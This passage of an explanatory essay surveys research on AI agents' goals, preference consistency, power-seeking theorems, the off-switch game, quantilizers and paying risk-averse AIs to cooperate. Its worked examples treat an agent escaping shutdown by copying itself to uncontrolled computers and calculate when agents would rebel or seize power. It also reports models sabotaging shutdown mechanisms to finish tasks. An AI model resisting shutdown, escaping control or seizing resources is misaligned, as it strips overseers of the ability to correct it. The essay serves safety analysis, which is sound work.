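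The agent in this theorem needs its model to pursue one fixed utility function, but Richens and Everitt also prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. For example, the inspector's knowledge of ovens would be equally useful to someone who wanted to crack parts.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive their goal as an instruction. A maintenance robot, for example, might be told to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.

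Suppose that on every goal with up to n successive subgoals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle 11 successive subgoals, 7.5 points for 101 and 2.4 points for 1,001. Longer plans need a better model because small errors about each step add up. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals but whose choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

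They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

This result assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it obeys Savage's axioms or has consistent preferences. It proves that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. A huge collection of separate rules, one for each goal and situation, would contain the same information if the rules worked well enough. "One world model" therefore means one accurate body of information about the environment, which could be spread across many parts of the agent.

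### What an agent's bets reveal

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. The agent can choose at random, might not see the whole state of the environment, and needs low regret only on average over a set of prediction tasks.

The proof turns each prediction into a bet between two options, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Suppose L is better, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. It then succeeds with probability (1 − w)u_L + w·u_R, which is w(u_L − u_R) below the best it could do. As a fraction of the best success rate, its regret is

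δ = w × (u_L − u_R) / u_L.

Regret is thus the probability of the wrong bet multiplied by its relative loss. If L succeeds 80% of the time and R 20%, the relative loss is 0.75, and an agent that bets wrongly a tenth of the time has a regret of 7.5%. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent that tosses a coin has a regret of only about 2%.

The same equation limits how often a competent agent can be wrong. If its average regret is 1% and the likelier outcome of every bet has a probability of at least 80%, it makes the wrong bet at most 1.3% of the time, so it must have some way to tell which outcome is more likely in almost every test. When the agent can see the full state, Nayebi uses bets on whether an action will lead to a particular state more than k times in n tries. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet reveals the transition probability.

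When part of the state is hidden, the agent also needs memory. Suppose a robot at a locked door must bet on whether it will get through. Its chance is 80% if it picked up the key earlier and 20% if it didn't, but the door looks the same in both cases. If its memory doesn't distinguish them, it must bet the same way in both, so its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to one. A wrong bet wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, a regret of 75% relative to the best bet. The robot's average regret is therefore 37.5% however it bets, and an agent with lower regret must remember whether it picked up the key.

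Nayebi also concludes that tests that fall into separate blocks, such as navigation and arithmetic, select for what the paper calls informational modularity. If the agent's average regret is δ, a block makes up a share p of the tests, and c is the relative penalty for a wrong bet, then the agent's memory can merge histories that need opposite bets in at most a fraction 2δ/(pc) of that block's cases. With an average regret of 1% and c = 0.75, this limit is about 5% for a block that makes up half the tests and 27% for one that makes up a tenth. For a block that makes up a hundredth, the formula gives no limit. Rare tasks put little pressure on the agent's memory because failing them adds little to its average regret, just as rare failures barely lower an average training score.

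The theorem's "modularity" requires the agent's memory to preserve the distinctions that each block tests, but a single undivided memory could do this for all the blocks. What an agent must represent always depends on the tests. Nayebi's agent, like the maintenance robot, gets a new goal with each task, so the theorem doesn't imply that selection favors agents with a goal of their own.

### Bayesian behavior without Bayesian calculation

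An agent can also behave as if it had a single prior without storing one. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the general argument in 2019. Suppose developers train a network with memory to predict coin tosses. Each training run uses a new coin, and half the coins land heads 70% of the time, while the other half do so 30% of the time.

In 1,000 runs, about 245 with the first kind of coin and 45 with the second begin with two heads. About 185 of these 290 runs continue with a third head. To minimize its average error, the network should therefore give heads a probability of 185/290, or about 64%, after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with the mix of training coins as the prior. The network can learn this probability from how often a third head follows two, even if nothing in it represents the two kinds of coin or calculates how likely each is.

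Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 on prediction tasks and on gambling tasks where the agent must learn which option pays best. The trained networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal computations were also similar, in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

A network trained for the highest average reward across many tasks will, if training works perfectly, behave like an expected-utility maximizer with the training tasks as its prior and the reward as its utility function. This supports the view that training produces maximizers. But developers supplied both the tasks and the reward, and the network is Bayes-optimal only for that mix of tasks. For example, suppose a network is trained to predict flips of coins that land heads at most 70% of the time. If it is later tested on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time and still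 follows Bayes' rule, it will never predict heads with a probability above 70%. In more unfamiliar situations, training may not determine what the network does at all.

### Dispositions that training may never unify

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, instead holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kinds of situation where they occurred. On this account, training builds a collection of dispositions, or shards, that different contexts activate to different degrees. An assistant might be strongly inclined to finish a program when a test fails, and to be cautious when a user mentions an illness, even if nothing in it ranks finished programs against health.

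Supporters of this view point out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people want sweet food, friendship and status for their own sake, and how much they want each depends on the situation. Some supporters argue that a simple, fixed goal is an unnatural result of any search process that produces an intelligent system, including evolution and machine-learning training. They also doubt that an agent with many changing values would choose to become a maximizer, since it would have to give up things it cares about now. Few people, for example, would take a pill that made them maximize one simple function for the rest of their lives.

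Their opponents reply, much as Grace does, that conflicts between dispositions are wasteful and a more capable agent will remove them. Suppose an assistant pays $50 to save its employer an hour when it books flights, but gives up an hour of the employer's time to save $10 when it orders supplies. After doing both, it has made the employer $40 poorer and saved no time. An agent that noticed this could use one rate for both tasks, somewhere between $10 and $50 an hour. Animals have little ability to rewrite their own dispositions, but software agents may be able to.

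As with the fruit cycle, this is a reason to remove one harmful conflict, not to fill every gap in preference. The assistant doesn't need to rank time against candor, for example, unless a choice requires trading one for the other. Some apparent conflicts are also harmless. An hour before a deadline is worth more than an hour on a quiet day, so using different rates may be sensible.

The pressure to reconcile dispositions should grow as an agent takes on more kinds of work, because more of its dispositions will conflict. But finding and removing every conflict would take more computation than any real agent has. Partial unification is therefore plausible on either view, and the disagreement is over how far it goes and whether it ends in a fixed goal. Even if shard theory is right about what training produces, a person or an AI system could still deliberately build a maximizer, a separate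 system that searches for plans with the highest score on some fixed measure.

### How consistent language models' preferences are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single utility function can describe the choices of a language model. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

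Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one and both standard deviations are one, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence of consistency, but the fitted utilities leave many answers unexplained.

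Combining results from the two presentation orders can hide one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks whichever outcome comes first will look indifferent between the two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the open-weight models it tested favored the first option to some degree. It also found few preference cycles, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change how an agent compares the others. Agents that follow minimax regret also violate this condition.

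A stricter test measures how often a model makes each choice. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, one noisy ranking could not explain the choices, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

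Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. This can produce a cycle, just as it can when three voters rank the same options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model's choices require, giving less weight to those it uses rarely. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4.

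| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

One ranking was enough to describe the answers in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Describing human answers to the moral dilemmas, pooled from many people, took about 2.6 rankings. These results resemble what shard theory would predict, but several rankings need not mean several sets of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took almost five rankings, even though there is only one right order, and the likely reason is patchy knowledge.

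Chawla and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can fail the stricter test without producing a single cycle. Many of the 500 outcomes also differ greatly in appeal, so comparing them is probably easier than comparing 50 jokes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large inconsistencies in six models' estimates of a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. These inconsistencies matter for assistants that choose on someone's behalf, but they aren't evidence about the models' own preferences.

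### Whether these preferences work as goals

A model could rank outcomes consistently when answering survey questions, yet the ranking could have little effect on anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and these functions correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompts came in pairs. One prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high, and the other promised funding for an outcome it ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which prompt had produced them.

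Entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the difference could easily be chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were able to write better, though, because entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, and this improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries that would fund a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

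If the fitted utilities were goals that the models pursued across tasks, the better prize should have improved their work. But the models may have cared about the outcome and doubted that a sponsor would really pay for it, in which case they had no reason to try harder. The study also measured only the quality of single pieces of writing, so it doesn't show whether a model's preferences guide its actions during a long task.

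### How much of the error is inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave the same model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into bias and variance, measured across these repeated answers instead of across training samples. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

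error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate.

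The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of several sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell much faster, which suggests that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

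Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as behavior becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but the larger model is more accurate and more consistent. Averaging four independent attempts would reduce its variance further, to 0.02. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces variance for o4-mini with up to 32 attempts, but point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

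Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The evidence for that is indirect. An archer with an unsteady hand has one goal and misses in a different direction each time, so inconsistent errors don't show that a system lacks a unified goal. The main tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for those tasks. They expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing.

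## Whether robust agents are safer or still seek power and options

Suppose a capable agent has a lasting goal that the people around it don't share. If the agent is cautious, it should be reluctant to risk what it has in a conflict with them. But cautious agents also insure themselves, which they can do by acquiring money, spare equipment or control over other people.

### Control as a gamble and as insurance

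Suppose an agent's utility from x units of resources is 1 − exp(−x/10), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent can have 10 units for sure or a 50% chance of 1,000. It takes the sure 10, which has a utility of 0.63, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.50. A risk-neutral agent would gamble, because the gamble yields 500 units on average.

Now suppose the agent that refused the big gamble has 10 units, but there is a 30% chance that people will shut it down and leave it with nothing. It can spend 4 units to remove this risk, say by copying itself to a computer they don't control. Accepting the risk is worth 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.442 to this agent and removing it is worth 0.451, so it removes the risk. The risk-neutral agent accepts the risk, because it prefers 7 units on average to a sure 6.

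Finally, suppose each agent can try to seize 1,000 units and put itself beyond anyone's control, but ends up with nothing if it fails. The table shows how high the chance of success must be before each agent tries.

| Chance of shutdown if it cooperates | Cautious agent | Risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 1% |
| 30% | 44% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.1% |

In every row, the cautious agent is far less willing to rebel than the risk-neutral agent. But as cooperation becomes less secure, the cautious agent will rebel at a lower chance of success, and easy, reliable ways of escaping control appeal to it more than to the risk-neutral agent.

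### The off-switch game

An agent may also accept correction because it is unsure of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know what an action is worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

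Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If she knows the action's value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 7, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. In general, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) },

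where U is the value of the action to her. Here Δ is 3, the smaller of 7 and 3. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and it waits because her decision gives it useful information for free.

This depends on her judgment. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 30%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes, the robot waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results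 to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot that is unsure of its own probabilities defers more readily. If it thinks the probability that the action is good could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and it judges each option by its worst case, then acting at once is worth 0. Waiting for a person who is wrong with probability e is worth 5 − 10e, so the robot will wait for anyone who is right more than half the time.

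The robot's objective must also be to satisfy the human's preferences. If its objective is instead to make paperclips, her veto gives it no information about how many paperclips an action will produce, so uncertainty gives it no reason to wait for her decision.

### Incomplete preferences and priority for shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version of the game in which the robot learns the person's utility from her choices. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A system that outputs a single best guess of her utility does not meet this condition.

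Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with how developers collect preferences. People who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one. Someone who can't rank two answers may pick the first today and the second tomorrow, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to that person. They conclude that the robot's model of a person must allow for options the person can't rank.

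The last proposal from Benavoli and colleagues responds to a theorem of Thornley's about shutdown buttons. An agent that prefers its button pressed or unpressed will try to influence whether people press it, and Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown command lexical priority. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the command, and considers its task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify disobedience. These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so no ordinary utility function can represent them.

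Giving obedience absolute priority can keep an agent from ever doing its task. If every action leaves a tiny chance that the agent will fail to obey, and that chance differs slightly between actions, the agent will put all its effort into reducing it. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that these strict priorities are hard to learn from human choices.

A model may resist shutdown even when told to allow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt usually takes precedence.

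### Power-seeking without maximization

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives an agent power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal.

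In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The table counts how many of the six assignments lead each decision rule to favor survival.

| Decision rule | Favor survival | Favor death | Tied | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
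| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Random choice among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

Survival does well under every rule because it leads to two of the three outcomes.

The general theorem concerns an agent whose decisions depend on a setting, such as its utility function, and compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. It assumes that for every setting that makes the agent favor A, n rearrangements of that setting make it favor B. The rearranged settings must be ones the agent could have, and no two rearrangements may produce the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule that meets these conditions retargetable. Under such a rule, among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. Many rules qualify when there are finitely many options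 and B contains n copies of A, including maximizing and choosing at random among satisfactory options. If gaining power makes 500 outcomes available for every one available without it, the ratio is at least 500 to one.

Making an agent a satisficer therefore doesn't remove the tendency. But the theorem is a counting result, and it applies equally to an agent that chooses at random or tries to do as badly as possible. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce one setting rather than another. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want systems they can direct to many tasks.

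The satisficer in the theorem also differs from the apartment hunter, who takes the first satisfactory option. If an agent considers small, familiar actions first and finds one that is good enough, it stops before considering plans that require great power, however many exist.

### Flexibility, reserves and satisficers that don't stop

Uncertainty gives robust agents a more direct reason to gather resources. Suppose an agent will learn tomorrow which of two equally likely jobs it must do. It earns 10 units if it has the right tool for the job and nothing otherwise. If it picks one tool today, it earns 5 units on average, so a risk-neutral agent would give up to 5 of the 10 units to keep both tools. The cautious agent from the first example values picking one tool today at only 3.8 units, so it would give up to 6.2.

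Such reserves are often harmless, like a plant's dormant seeds or a firm's spare machines. They become dangerous when the agent takes them from others or can use them to resist correction.

Some robust agents want fewer options. The worst-case agent with the coin ticket would pay to give up its right to swap the ticket, and the student who minimizes regret would pay someone to make her study. But neither would have a reason to pay if they learned to stick to their plans.

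The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, even though it seems to need only enough resources to meet its standard. If it needs a plan with an expected value of at least 75, one satisfactory plan is to build a system that maximizes that value. Nothing in the satisficer's rule counts against this plan, but the satisficer has no particular reason to prefer it and may never adopt it.

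A limited goal isn't enough to make an agent stop. Suppose an agent maximizes the probability that it has made 100 paperclips. After it has made and counted them, a second count, a guard and a spare factory would each raise that probability slightly. To stop, the agent also needs a standard for how much certainty is enough.

### What convergence implies about one agent

Developers don't choose goals at random, so a result about most goals may not hold for the agent they build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models ignorance about an agent's goals as a randomly generated utility function that favors no outcome in advance. The modeled agent maximizes expected utility, so the results may not apply to one that follows maxmin or minimax regret. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but concludes that the claim may not help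 much in predicting behavior, because power doesn't rank every pair of options. If one path leads to a cherry or an apple and another to a pear or a plum, an observer has to know the agent's tastes to predict its choice.

An agent's actions are easier to predict when it could gain nearly absolute power. Suppose each of 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favorite. If one action keeps 55 of them available and another keeps the other 45, someone who predicts the first action will be right 55% of the time. If the split is 99 to one, the prediction will be right 99% of the time.

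Tarsney was responding to two skeptical papers from 2024. In Tarsney's account, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for most purposes but doubts that power is one of them. David Thorstad argues that the formal theorems don't strongly support fears of catastrophe.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the others to pursue one. Money would help most people achieve most of their goals, but few would rob their friends to get it. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that an agent would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power. Defenders of the prediction can answer that this only restates the problem of giving the agent goals that weigh against doing so. A cautious agent may still lack such goals, since it can be averse to losing its own resources but indifferent to what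 happens to anyone else.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit an agent is to keep its behavior close to something familiar. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in that situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to how common each action was. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm of any kind is also at most 1/q times as large.

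Suppose scores are roughly normally distributed, but one action in 10,000 gets the highest score and is ruinous in a way the score doesn't measure. A maximizer will always take that action.

| Share q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Chance of the ruinous action | Chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 63% |
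| 1% | 2.67 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The quantilizer gets much of the benefit of optimizing with a small risk per choice, but the risk adds up over many independent choices.

A quantilizer's safety also depends heavily on the base distribution the developer picks. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over the options, where outcomes that require power can be the most numerous. If the base distribution is ordinary human behavior, plans to seize power are rare, and the counting argument no longer applies. But if the task requires something people almost never do, the developer has to make q very small, which weakens the guarantee.

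### Paying a risk-averse agent to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse over their own resources, as extra protection in case they turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. People would pay these systems and let them spend the money as they like, subject to some checks. The suggested utility function is

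u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is wealth in dollars and α, the degree of risk aversion, is 0.01 in most of the examples. An agent with this function is just as cautious when it is rich as when it is poor.

Suppose an AI has a chance s of taking over the universe if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks people will keep a promise of payment with probability p, cooperation is the better choice when the payment is more than

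(1/α) × log( p / (p − s) ).

With s at 50%, this gives the following amounts.

| Chance that people pay | Payment a risk-averse AI needs | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The $394 can be paid as a wage of about 10 cents a day. But the deal works only if the AI is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, so it can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. Forethought hopes that less powerful systems would cooperate first, reveal any unintended goals and help with safety research.

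Making an AI more risk-averse does not always make it safer. If its coefficient of absolute risk aversion, α, is above about 0.072, the AI would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

This agent maximizes expected utility and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. Forethought cites this as a reason to think an AI wouldn't reason its way out of its caution. The proposal can therefore use an expected utility maximizer, as long as its utility function has the right shape.

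A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying AIs might remove warning shots, because an AI would then rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI revealing its unintended goals for money also provides a warning, without doing damage. Other critics object that some of the work people most want from AI, such as solving alignment, may require a willingness to take risks.

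### Training language models to be risk-averse

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give this kind of risk aversion to four Gemma and Qwen language models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to respond as it would with a description in its prompt. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing everything otherwise. An agent with α = 0.01 takes the first option.

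The training made the two Gemma models nearly as risk-averse as the prompt did, but had less effect on the Qwen models. On questions in a different form, such as ones with the decision hidden inside a larger task, the best-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples of the original questions. On Gemma, training on worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

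All four models also came to show a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If this means they discount the future more, later payments will have to be larger. Forethought calculates that a $394 payment would have to rise to about $633 if it came five years later and the AI discounted by 10% a year, or to about $3,000 at 50% a year.

The gambles in these tests were hypothetical, and none of the models had a real chance to gain power. Dhoot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to questions about astronomically high stakes. It is uncertain whether this risk aversion would also affect what a model does, especially since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had no reliable effect on their effort.

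### What the agent is averse to and what it counts as a loss

Whether caution makes an agent safer depends on what it is averse to losing, the baseline from which it measures losses, and whether control over people would lower its risk. Forethought's utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. Compared with having nothing, gaining the universe adds at most 1 to the agent's utility, while a debt of $1,000 subtracts about 22,000. An agent with this function and no money would pay about $116 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,000, which is an expected loss of 10 cents. The missing lower limit matters little if having nothing is the worst that can happen to the agent. If it can imagine much worse outcomes, it may take extreme measures to prevent them.

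Forethought discusses an AI that is risk-averse about resources and values only human welfare. If it can turn resources into welfare at a fixed rate, it is risk-averse about welfare too. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose goal is to maximize welfare without constraints, and considers it a better fit for AIs whose main goal is to follow instructions within set limits.

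Takeover could also appeal to a cautious agent because it reduces variance. An AI that wants paperclips may expect the number in the distant future to depend on many events it can't predict, and controlling the world would make that number less uncertain. Forethought estimates that this adds very little to the appeal of rebellion and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it. Critics add that an AI that expects enemies to destroy what it values may want far more resources to defend itself.

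People can change whether control lowers an agent's risk. In the first example, the agent used 4 of its 10 units to escape a 30% chance of shutdown. If people promised to let it keep 0.3 units after a shutdown, it would do slightly better to accept the risk. If escaping took only 1 unit, they would have to promise about 7 units. The promise would work only if the agent believed it and cared about losing its resources rather than about continuing to run.
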